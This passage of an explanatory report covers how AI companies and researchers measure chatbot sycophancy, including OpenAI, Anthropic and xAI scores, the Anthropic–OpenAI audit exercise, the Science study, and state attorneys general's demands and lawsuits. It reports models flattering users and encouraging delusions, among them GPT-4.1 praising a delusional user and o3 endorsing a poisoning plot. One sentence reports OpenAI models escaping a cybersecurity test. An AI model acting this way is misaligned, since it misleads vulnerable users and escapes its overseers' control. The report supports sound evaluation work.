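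- **OpenAI may have used another method.** For its tests of disallowed content, it compared the two models' answers to the same prompts, using a paired test called McNemar's. It did not say whether it did this for emotional reliance, where conversations diverge as soon as the models give different answers.
- **The threshold may have been different.** In parts of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used 10%. That would lower the limit to about 107.

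A "not statistically significant" change is one that chance alone could plausibly produce, which is weak reassurance when the test is small. This does not suggest that OpenAI misreported the result. OpenAI also said that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses among real users during online experiments, but it gave no figures. It said it would investigate why the online and offline results differed.

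Later results give some reason to think that the decline was real. In August, OpenAI published new scores for both models and for two updates to GPT-5.5 Instant:

| Model | Emotional reliance | Failing messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.987 | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, at launch | 0.965 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 0.988 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.989 | 1.1% |
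| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | 0.961 | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August version | 0.965 | 3.5% |

The launch version of GPT-5.5 Instant again did worse than its predecessor, and the May update did about as well as the predecessor had. These results are what one would expect if OpenAI had found and fixed a real problem, but chance could still explain them, particularly if both cards used the same scenarios.

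The gain disappeared in the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in August. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as "largely comparable" with the June update except on self-harm, where it reported a significant decline, from 0.967 to 0.901. But the share of messages failing on emotional reliance also more than tripled. By the same rough formula, that rise is statistically significant unless the test had fewer than about 240 effective messages per model.

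The GPT-5 card of August 2025 does not give the number of conversations in its sycophancy test, which readers need to judge whether the test was large enough to support its comparisons. If the scores are shares of answers, then by the same formula about 80 conversations would have been enough to show that gpt-5-main flattered users less than GPT-4o did. Showing that gpt-5-thinking was better than gpt-5-main would have taken about 2,300.

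### Measurements OpenAI could already publish

Two parts of the GPT-5.6 card suggest that OpenAI has the means to report on sycophancy again without much new work.

The first concerns whether a second model can detect bad behaviour by reading GPT-5.6's written reasoning. In some of these tests, a patient proposes a diagnosis or a user suggests the answer to a moral question, and the second model judges whether the suggestion influenced GPT-5.6's answer. This is close to the test of suggested answers that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023. To score the second model, OpenAI needs to know when users' opinions did sway GPT-5.6. In the text of the card, however, OpenAI discusses how well the influence could be detected, but not how often it occurred.

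The second is a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow such use of their data, and had the new model write a new final answer to each. It then labelled the new answers automatically. The simulation predicted that the share of answers breaking its mental health policy would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. In the adversarial mental health test, which uses deliberately difficult conversations, 0.9% of the model's messages failed, so scores from such tests can be far from the rate in ordinary use.

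The simulation replaces only the last answer, so it cannot show how a user would respond to weeks of flattery, and OpenAI warns that the automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. When OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the typical estimate for disallowed content was off by a factor of 1.2. That is accurate enough to detect a fall in sycophancy as large as the one OpenAI reported for GPT-5. Because a simulation needs only old conversations, OpenAI could publish the result before anyone outside the company had used the new model. The 2025 figures for real traffic came from A/B tests, which required some users to try the model first.

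## August 2025 to 2026: sycophancy results from other companies and independent researchers

Anthropic and xAI have also published sycophancy results for their models. xAI's scores became much worse with Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and improved again the following spring. Anthropic mostly reports how a model compares with its predecessors and rivals. Independent researchers have found that chatbots side with users far more often than the lowest company scores would suggest, largely because these researchers ask about quarrels and personal decisions instead of facts.

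### Anthropic's simulated conversations

Anthropic uses models to test other models. It introduced the method in its system card for Claude 4 in 2025, and Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers write a short instruction, or seed prompt, about a situation they want to explore.
2. An auditing model, itself a version of Claude, plays the user. It also writes the system prompt and invents any documents or tools that the situation needs.
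3. The model under test answers, and the two go on talking for many turns.
4. Another Claude model reads the conversation and scores it on a list of behaviours. Sycophancy is one, and encouraging a user's delusions is another.

As in OpenAI's later "dynamic" tests, the simulated user can persist when the model objects. The scores are averages over the situations that the researchers happened to choose, and Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute values are not meaningful. A clear gap between two models that faced the same situations is informative, but scores from two system cards may not be comparable if Anthropic changed the seed prompts in between.

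Anthropic's alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.5 covers sycophancy. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Opus 4.7 top marks on both sycophancy and the encouragement of delusions, and rated it much better than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, according to Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Anthropic used its own test for this comparison. Its idea of a good answer presumably shapes both Claude and the grader, which would give Claude an advantage even if nobody intended one.

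Anthropic described sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging. The caveat makes the claim more believable because a company can lower a sycophancy score by making its model discouraging, and readers can only detect this if the company measures discouragement too.

It is unclear what Claude Opus 5.5 scored, or whether Anthropic published a separate sycophancy figure for it.

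### xAI's scores from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6

xAI has published sycophancy scores for at least five models. For the earliest three it used the test of suggested answers that Sharma and colleagues released in 2023. One question is about the elements in sodium bicarbonate, and the user wrongly suggests nitrogen.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results for a version that reasons before answering and a version that answers directly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers a version that works alone and a version in which several agents work together, and adds two further tests. Lower scores are better in all three.

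| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the user's wrong suggestion | 0.07 | 0.19 reasoning; 0.23 direct | 0.04 alone; 0.03 several agents |
| Answers differently to users with opposite beliefs | 0.36 | Not reported | 0.35 alone; 0.38 several agents |
| Confirms a user's delusions | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 alone |

Grok 4.1 followed wrong suggestions about three times as often as Grok 4. The rise is probably real, since Grok 4.1 also did worst on the delusion test, which uses quite different conversations. xAI introduced Grok 4.1 as a model with "more natural, fluid dialogue". Training for a more pleasant manner could have made it more sycophantic, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o, but xAI published nothing that would test this explanation.

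xAI did not comment on the rise, writing only that training the model to be less sycophantic "reduces its sycophancy". This could be true if an earlier version of Grok 4.1 had scored even worse, but xAI gave no score for one. In April 2026 it described Grok 4.20 as less sycophantic than Grok 4 without mentioning Grok 4.1 in the comparison, so a customer who read only the newest card would not have learned that the score had risen and then fallen. Still, xAI published a bad result on a test that anyone can run, so outsiders could see the problem without relying on the company's opinion.

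The scores for opposite beliefs are much worse than those for wrong suggestions. To test opposite beliefs, xAI makes two copies of a real conversation, such as one about UFO sightings. The user believes in aliens in one copy but not in the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ substantially. Grok 4.20 almost always kept its correct answer about a chemical fact, but its answers differed substantially in about a third of these pairs.

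Some of that difference may be harmless. A good answer to a believer might discuss the evidence for aliens in more detail, because that is where the user is mistaken. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, and xAI does not report how often two answers differ when the user's belief stays the same. Without that baseline, 0.35 is hard to interpret, but it is still a reason not to judge the model by the 0.04.

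xAI also changed its description of the wrong-suggestion test. For Grok 4, xAI defined the score as the average relative change in accuracy. For Grok 4.20 it was the percentage of answers that changed. A hypothetical case shows why this matters. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on its own. When users suggest wrong answers, ten answers change: six go from right to wrong, and four from one wrong answer to another. The model now gets 74 right, and the same results give three different scores:

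- share of answers that changed: 10 ÷ 100 = 10%;
- fall in accuracy: 80% − 74% = 6 percentage points;
- relative fall in accuracy: 6 ÷ 80 = 7.5%.

xAI gives Grok 4 a score of 0.07 under both definitions. They may happen to agree, but it is more likely that one of the descriptions is inaccurate.

Reported sycophancy rates then fell close to zero. Elon Musk called Grok 4.5 "maximally truth-seeking" when xAI launched it on 8 July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports a sycophancy rate of 0.01%, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 0.04%. The difference is three more failures in 10,000, and xAI does not say how many questions it asked, so this is weak evidence that Grok 4.6 is more sycophantic.

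The drop from 4% for Grok 4.20 to 0.01% for Grok 4.5 is more puzzling. xAI had replaced the public test with an internal one, in which users state their wrong answers confidently instead of tentatively. The new questions may be easier, or the training may have worked extremely well. xAI may also have mixed up the units, because earlier cards gave rates as fractions, and 0.01 as a fraction is 1%. If the 0.01% figure is correct, the test has almost no room to show further improvement.

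xAI dropped the more demanding tests at the same time. Neither card has a section for delusions or for pairs of users with opposite beliefs. The closest replacement in the Grok 4.5 card is a test of "epistemic bias", which compares answers to opposing framings of a contentious question, and there the model scored 20.4%. The list of tests for Grok 4.6 does not include it.

The company, by then renamed SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026). A day later, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) described the release as the second in a row without a model card. If so, the company published the sycophancy scores for both models after their release.

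### Google, Meta, Microsoft and the companion apps

It is unclear whether Google, Meta or Microsoft publishes sycophancy scores for its models. The same is true of Character Technologies, whose Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and Replika, which offers an artificial friend or partner. Outside tests cover only some of these companies' models. Anthropic scored Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the *Science* study discussed below included models from Google and Meta.

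Sycophancy scores would be especially useful for companion apps, where a test of chemistry questions would reveal very little. People use these apps for affection and support, so the companies have more reason than most to make their chatbots agreeable.

| Company | Latest model with a known result | Result at release? | Metric | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5; Opus 5.5 unclear | Yes, if the card came with the model, as Anthropic promises | Alignment assessment: "markedly improved" | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
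| xAI | Grok 4.6 | Apparently not | Fall in accuracy after a wrong suggestion: 0.04% | Grok 4.5 |
| Google | None known | Unclear | – | – |
| Meta | None known | Unclear | – | – |
| Microsoft | None known | Unclear | – | – |
| Character Technologies | None known | Unclear | – | – |
| Replika | None known | Unclear | – | – |

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's models. They published the results on 27 August, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. Customers were already using all of the tested models, so the exercise was not a pre-deployment evaluation.

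Anthropic ran the same tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It accessed OpenAI's models through the developer API, with some safety filters relaxed. The auditing model used 250 seed prompts. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

Every model except o3 struggled with sycophancy to some degree. Usually this meant too much praise and agreement, but all six sometimes endorsed worrying decisions by simulated users who seemed delusional or manic. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did so most often. They tended to question the user's belief and suggest seeking help at first, then become encouraging after the user had ignored this advice for a few turns. A test with only one message per conversation would have missed this change.

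In one conversation, a user who had stopped taking an antipsychotic drug believed that a friend could put out streetlights by walking under them. GPT-4.1 said it was "honored to witness this moment of discovery". Even o3 failed in some cases. When the auditing model told it to emphasise empathy and then played a cancer patient who suspected her oncologist of poisoning her, o3 went along with her increasingly implausible account of a plot involving organised crime and several murders. It never suggested that she might be mentally unwell.

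Claude was both the simulated user and the judge. The judge normally wasn't told which model it was scoring, but it could still have given higher scores to answers in Claude's own style. The results are somewhat reassuring on this point, because the best model was OpenAI's and one of the two worst on delusions was Anthropic's. Bowman and colleagues also ran OpenAI's models in software built for Claude, which caused errors when the models tried to use tools, though the team thought this made little difference to the sycophancy results. They tested the models outside ChatGPT and the Claude app, so ordinary users may have had a somewhat different experience. For example, Anthropic had recently changed its system prompts to reduce sycophancy.

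OpenAI published its findings on Claude the same day. Anthropic said they provided new evidence on alignment, robustness and instruction following, which suggests that sycophancy was not the main subject of OpenAI's tests.

Anthropic published an unflattering finding about its own flagship model from the joint exercise. It later reported "moderate progress" on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic expected such joint work to remain a small part of its testing because the arrangements take a lot of effort, and thought that releasing test materials for others to use would accomplish more.

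### The *Science* study

Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and four colleagues published the best-known independent study in *Science* in March 2026. They gave real requests for personal advice to 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, and compared the models' answers with people's replies to the same requests.

English-language reports said that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean essay on the study, argues that this should be 49 percentage points. The difference is large, because people affirmed the user's actions in 39% of cases:

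- 49% more often: 39% × 1.49 ≈ 58%;
- 49 percentage points more often: 39% + 49% = 88%.

Lee is probably right. The most affirming model, one of Meta's Llama models, told users they were right 94% of the time. The Korean press reported this as 55 percentage points above the human average, and also gave the 49 figure in percentage points.

In many of these requests the user had behaved well, so a high rate of affirmation is not wrong in itself. The researchers therefore also took about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, choosing only posts where most commenters had blamed the writer. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them. Reddit commenters can be wrong, but they are unlikely to have been wrong in about half of these cases. The models also justified 47% of actions that were harmful or illegal, such as lying or forging documents.

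The team then ran experiments on the effects of sycophancy with 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make peace. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. A company that judges a model by whether users come back would therefore tend to choose the more harmful version, much as OpenAI did when it relied on its A/B test in April 2025.

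Independent evidence on OpenAI's newer models is more encouraging. Digital Trends reports that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Both findings agree with the direction of OpenAI's own scores.

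Factual sycophancy also persists, despite xAI's 0.01% figure. A report by UNESCO and University College London found that many models give correct facts about climate change but quickly abandon them when a user objects, according to TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert*.

### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Anthropic has also measured sycophancy in conversations where people ask Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found it in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality, according to a passage from the company's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* that Willison quotes in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*.

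The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise that matched the merit of the user's ideas, and spoke frankly. These criteria are sensible, and they are more than OpenAI disclosed about its test for GPT-5. The breakdown by subject is particularly useful because the 25% figure is more relevant than the 9% figure to someone deciding whether to consult Claude about a marriage.

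The figures describe how Claude behaved with people already using it, so they could not have informed the decision to release it. They could help with the next release if Anthropic gave its simulated users more questions about relationships and spirituality.

### Why the scores cannot produce a ranking

The sycophancy figures for Grok 4.6 (0.04%) and Claude (9%) count different things, so the 225-fold difference between them does not mean that Grok is less sycophantic.

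| Figure | Behaviour counted | Conversations | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04%, Grok 4.6 | Dropping a correct answer for the user's wrong one | Factual questions with misleading context | Average fall in accuracy |
| 35%, Grok 4.20 | Answering differently to users with opposite beliefs | Pairs adapted from real conversations | Pairs of answers |
| 9%, Claude | Failing to push back, hold a position, praise in proportion or speak frankly | Requests for personal guidance | Conversations |
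| Probably 88%, 11 models | Telling users that they acted rightly | Requests for advice | Answers |
| 51%, the same 11 models | Siding with the writer | Reddit posts whose writers most commenters had blamed | Answers |

The last two rows come from the same models in the same study. Changing the prompts and the definition of a failure moved the figure by 37 points.

Units matter too. Anthropic counts a conversation as sycophantic if it includes sycophantic behaviour, so a long conversation has more chances to fail. Suppose that each answer has a 2% chance of being sycophantic, independently of the others. The share of conversations with at least one such answer is then

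1 − 0.98ⁿ,

where *n* is the number of answers. It is about 10% for conversations with five answers and 38% for those with 24. The model's behaviour is the same in both. Part of the gap between spirituality and other subjects could come from longer conversations, though nothing in the quoted figures settles this.

Each team also has its own grader. Anthropic uses a classifier for real conversations and Claude for simulated ones. Graders can disagree about whether a warm answer is flattery or good manners, and their results also depend on which behaviour they are set up to detect. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes an October 2026 study in which four researchers found separate internal representations of flattery, sycophantic agreement and justified agreement in language models. They could strengthen or weaken each one without much effect on the other two. A model might therefore stop flattering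 people but still agree with their mistakes, and a single sycophancy score would not show the difference.

TechRadar's reporter saw something similar when he argued with ChatGPT about climate change. ChatGPT kept to the scientific consensus throughout, but when he threatened to leave, it apologised for being "too defensive" and told him his claims had merit. Its replies would pass a test that checks whether a model abandons facts, but would probably fail one that checks for undeserved praise.

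### What a common test would need

A common test would have to give every model the same conversations, score them with the same grader and report the results in the same unit. It would also need to include users who are right, so that a model could not get a perfect score by contradicting every user.

The test should score factual errors, undeserved praise, personal disputes and delusions separately, and some of the conversations should be long. The organisers would have to check the grader against human judgments, publish the number of conversations and keep some of the conversations secret from developers. The need for secrecy is a good reason to let an outside body run the test, provided that companies give that body access to the release candidate before release, with the system prompt customers will get.

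Parts of such a test already exist. xAI used the questions from Sharma and colleagues for three models before switching to its own, and it based its delusion test on Petri 2.0, an auditing tool published on Anthropic's research site. Clubic's *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* describes Psychosis-Bench, developed by researchers at King's College London and elsewhere, which tests a model in 16 scenarios of 12 exchanges each with a user who has delusional beliefs. But xAI rewrote Petri's scenarios for its own purposes, and Psychosis-Bench does not cover everyday flattery.

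There is no sign that the main developers have agreed to report results from any one of these tests. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 4.7 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 comes closest to a common test, but Anthropic competes with Google and xAI and could test their models only once they were available to customers.

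## November 2025 to 2026: the attorneys general's request and the companies' answers

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, asked 13 AI companies to commit publicly to releasing safety test results, including those for sycophancy, before rollouts. None of the companies appears to have agreed. Nine states have since sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, but press reports of their demands do not mention publishing test results.

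### From Georgetown's list to the letter

The request's wording comes from a list of 17 remedies that Georgetown Law published on 3 November 2025. The last was that companies should "publicly commit to releasing safety testing results (including sycophancy evaluations) before rollouts". The three former officials who wrote the list doubted that companies would adopt it on their own, since parts of it could cost them revenue. They hoped policymakers and law enforcers would find it useful too.

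Within weeks, the state attorneys general (2025) made almost the same request, as item 12 of 16 in a letter dated 9 December. They changed only the words in brackets, to "including sycophantic and delusional output evaluations". The letter does not cite Georgetown, but nine of its 16 items closely follow Georgetown's list. One of the nine repeats a small mistake: both documents list better channels for user complaints under protections for employees who raise concerns.

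The attorneys general left out Georgetown's proposal that companies publish their internal research on whether memory and long sessions make a chatbot more sycophantic. That research would have helped readers judge how far to trust a score from short test conversations.

Adding "delusional" greatly widened the request. The letter applies the word to the chatbot's output, not the user's state of mind, and it covers anything "either false or likely to mislead the user", including output in which a chatbot presents itself as human. By this definition, a wrong date for a battle is a delusional output. The factual accuracy tests that OpenAI already publishes would therefore cover part of the request, but not one of the letter's examples, in which a chatbot insisted to a user that it was real and was blushing because of him.

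Item 12 does not define "rollouts", though the ordinary meaning includes updates to existing models. It sets no minimum notice, so a company could comply by publishing an hour before release. It does not name any particular test. Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, it has no exception for dangerous findings, although "safety testing results" would normally include results from tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

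### How item 12 fits the other requests

Four of the letter's other requests affect how much a published sycophancy score would be worth.

| Item | What companies should do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs | Before offering them to the public |
| 8c | Let outsiders evaluate systems and publish their findings without the company's approval | Evaluation before release; no date for the findings |
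| 9 | Log incidents and corrections publicly, and publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy | After problems appear |
| 11 | Report datasets, sources and areas where a model could be biased, sycophantic or delusional | No date |
| 12 | Commit publicly to releasing test results | Before rollouts |

Item 2 closes a gap in the White House commitments, under which a company that never tested for sycophancy had nothing to report. A company that accepted items 2 and 12 would have to run a test and publish the result. But the two items may not cover the same releases. Item 2 applies to models that a company offers to the public, and a developer could argue that a new personality for an old model is not a new offer.

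Item 8c would give the public a check on the company's own figures. Academics or campaigners could test a release candidate and publish a bad result even if the company objected.

In item 11, the attorneys general ask where a model is weakest, which a single score cannot show. Anthropic's breakdown of Claude's sycophancy by subject is the kind of information that would satisfy this request. The complaint statistics in item 9 would come later but could expose a poor test. If a company reported almost no sycophancy before release and then received thousands of complaints about it, readers would know to distrust the next score.

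The letter sets no score at which a company should hold a model back. In item 3, the attorneys general ask companies to recall products if they "cannot stem" dangerous outputs, which leaves the decision to the company. A developer could therefore publish a very bad score, release the model the next day and still comply with item 12.

### The letter's legal standing

The letter creates no duty to publish anything, because joint letters from attorneys general have no legal force, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*. But they document that a company was warned, which may help persuade a judge later. Forty-four attorneys general had already sent AI companies a letter on children's safety in August, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter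 to AI Industry Leaders* (2025).

In their December letter, the state attorneys general warned that the companies might already be breaking state laws. These laws require businesses to warn users of risks and protect children's privacy online, and they prohibit marketing defective products and engaging in unfair or deceptive practices. They added that criminal law might apply when a chatbot encourages someone to commit a crime or suicide.

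None of these duties clearly requires a company to publish test scores. A company might satisfy a duty to warn with an on-screen notice, which the attorneys general request in item 4. Deception law mainly concerns what a business tells its customers or misleadingly leaves out. In item 11, the attorneys general call for "mandatory" public reporting, but only a statute or a court order could make reporting mandatory.

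The words "publicly commit" may matter legally. If a company promised to publish results before every rollout and then released a model without them, an attorney general could argue that the promise had deceived customers. The state would have to prove its case, but the company would face a greater risk than if it had promised nothing. A cautious legal department might therefore advise against the promise, even if the company intended to publish the results.

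The signatories represented 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. California and Texas did not sign. California's absence stands out because the letter lists addresses there for 11 of the 13 companies. However, other states can still enforce their consumer laws against businesses that serve their residents.

### What the companies answered

The attorneys general asked the companies to confirm by email, no later than 16 January 2026, their commitment to all 16 changes. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) adds that companies were to schedule meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

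| Public answer on item 12 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Commitment | None found |
| General statement of concern | OpenAI |
| Refusal | None found |
| Declined to comment to the press | Google, Microsoft |
| No answer found | Anthropic, Apple, Chai AI, Character Technologies, Luka, Meta, Nomi AI, Perplexity AI, Replika, xAI |

OpenAI said it shared the attorneys general's concerns and was reviewing their letter, according to *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025). It described its work training ChatGPT to recognise distress and direct people to real-world support. The statement did not mention sycophancy scores or publishing test results.

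Google and Microsoft declined to comment, and Apple and Meta did not immediately respond, according to *Big Tech warned over AI 'delusional' outputs by US attorneys general* (Rozen, 2025). Declining to comment to a reporter does not mean a company refused the attorneys general's request. These exchanges also took place within days of the letter, more than a month before the deadline, so they are poor evidence of what any company finally decided.

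Seven web searches for later replies found no formal answer from any of the 13 companies and no acceptance of item 12. The searches did not cover the companies' own websites, which might contain a reply. Companies may also have answered privately, as the attorneys general had invited them to. A private answer could settle most of the 16 requests, but not item 12, which asks for a public commitment.

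In late November, 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to ban state AI laws, partly because of "sycophantic and delusional" AI outputs. In the week of the letter, President Trump announced that he would sign an executive order to curb the states' power over AI, Friedman reported. The companies therefore had some reason to wait, since a company that expected the federal government to win this dispute had little incentive to make promises to the states.

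At least one signatory, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026), sued Character Technologies on 8 January, eight days before replies were due.

### Whether results should come out first

Publishing results before a rollout would give outsiders a chance to object before users are exposed to a model, and it would also make it harder for a company to skip a test. If OpenAI had been required to publish a sycophancy score before its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, its staff would have noticed that they had no such test. This would help even if nobody outside the company read the results in time.

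Georgetown Law also wanted consistent criteria and figures over time, so the public could judge whether harm was falling. Item 12 would help with the timing but would not make the figures consistent.

No company seems to have argued publicly against item 12, but one foreseeable objection is that developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so early results may describe a version that nobody will use. This applies to sycophancy more than to many other risks, because a developer can rewrite a system prompt in an evening and change a chatbot's manner, while its knowledge of virology stays much the same. But an automated test on a fixed set of conversations should be quick to repeat, so the company could publish the score for the release candidate, test the final version and correct the figure if it had changed.

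Frequent small updates are also a practical problem. OpenAI's release notes listed ten changes to existing ChatGPT models and features in the 18 months after May 2025, about one every eight weeks. Writing a full system card for each would take a lot of work and give readers little information. A sycophancy score, with the number of conversations and a description of the test, would fit on a page. The burden would be heavier for a small developer with few safety staff, and item 12 makes no allowance for size.

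Read literally, item 12 could delay a repair. OpenAI's emergency fixes to GPT-4o in April 2025 were rollouts in the ordinary sense, and delaying them to prepare a report would have helped nobody. A workable promise would let companies make urgent fixes immediately and publish the test results afterwards.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection. Publishing results early would alert competitors to a coming launch, but OpenAI did the same when it published some of Astra's test figures two days before the release. A sycophancy score reveals very little about how a company trained its model. A company might lose customers over a bad score, but those customers have the most use for the information.

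Item 12 should have an exception for safety findings that could be misused, such as the details of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack. Sycophancy scores hardly need this exception, because knowing that a chatbot flatters its users would not help anyone make a weapon.

Technology advocates also say that complying with 50 sets of state rules would hobble American companies, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. This argument has little force against this request, because the 42 attorneys general all asked for the same thing and a company could satisfy them with one public document.

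Early publication has two limits that better drafting would not remove. First, a company cannot measure sycophancy in real traffic until people use the model, so those measurements would have to come later. Second, a company that must publish a score before launch has a reason to choose an easy test. Publishing xAI's near-zero rates sooner, for example, would not have made them easier to interpret.

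The only serious objections to publishing sycophancy scores before release are late changes and frequent updates. A company could address both by publishing short, dated results and exempting urgent fixes. The case for publishing the other results item 12 covers is more mixed. The attorneys general might have had a better chance of a positive answer if they had asked only for sycophancy results.

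### Florida's lawsuit

On 1 June 2026, Florida, whose attorney general had signed the December letter, became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman, the chief executive. According to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, it opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's slogan "Built with safety in mind", to which the state replies "Not so".

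Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including to families, in advertisements that did not disclose that it can make mistakes. It cites an international study in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events contained errors. It also alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature reinforced whatever people told it about themselves and drew them into using it more. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Lawsuit against OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman claims company concealed serious risks*.

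These allegations are unproven. OpenAI has denied that its products were connected to a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which Uthmeier is investigating separately, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

Florida's suit has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. According to PPC Land (2026), the state seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the surrender of profits and a court order. The reported demands do not include publishing safety tests, but an order against deceptive claims could limit what OpenAI says about its testing.

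In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues, most of whom had signed the December letter, wrote to OpenAI with concerns about its testing. They told it to preserve its records of the incident, including any internal complaints about safeguards for testing, and to stop tests that prompted models to carry out advanced attacks. They did not ask it to publish any results.

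### The eight lawsuits of October 2026

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. All but Arizona, Kansas and Nebraska had signed the December letter, judging by the list of signatories in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

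The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT therefore reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. The letter made a similar complaint about sycophancy. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading users about whether it had tested ChatGPT adequately, while weakening safeguards to increase revenue, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Field (2026), in *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks*, reports that the states also claim OpenAI did so knowingly.

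That claim could make OpenAI's internal tests important evidence. The states would probably want to see which tests the company ran, what the results were and who read them, to show that it knew of a risk. Some unpublished scores might then become public in court, but years too late to help the people who used the models. OpenAI could cite published scores to show that it had hidden nothing, while the states could use a bad score to show that it had known about the problem and released the model anyway.

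According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), the states want civil penalties and orders barring OpenAI from making misleading safety claims, and some want it to delete data on minors. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) also lists demands for damages, changes to how ChatGPT treats young users, and a ban on developing models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can ensure that they share human values. Neither article mentions an order to publish safety tests.

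At least five states had asked OpenAI to publish its results when they could not compel it to, but apparently did not demand this when they sued. The most likely reason is that the suits were based on consumer-protection law, which gives a court a clear reason to stop a company from making false claims, but a weaker one to require it to publish a particular document before every release.

OpenAI responded by pointing to its protections for teenagers, such as parental controls and break reminders. Its spokesman said that "no system can be perfect" and that the company would keep working with experts and the states (McLaughlin, 2026, *States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Gives Young Users Dangerous Advice*). In the reported statements, OpenAI does not answer the allegation about testing. OpenAI has also said that 90% of its teenage users use ChatGPT only for learning, building skills or being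 productive, and that half of those who use it for conversation take a break when reminded. These figures do not show how the model answers a teenager in distress.

Some of the states' allegations may concern versions of ChatGPT older than the one OpenAI introduced for teenagers in August 2026, which has stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The states reply that adding safeguards does not prove the chatbot is now safe. In early December, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) still described the states' claims as allegations in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.

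## 2026: laws and new company promises on publishing safety tests

Since 1 January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish some of their safety results by the time they release a model. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union asks for a much fuller report, but most of it goes to a regulator. The three state laws deal with catastrophes and leave out sycophancy, which the European rules might cover in some cases. The promises companies made in 2026 add little on publication.

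### California's SB 53

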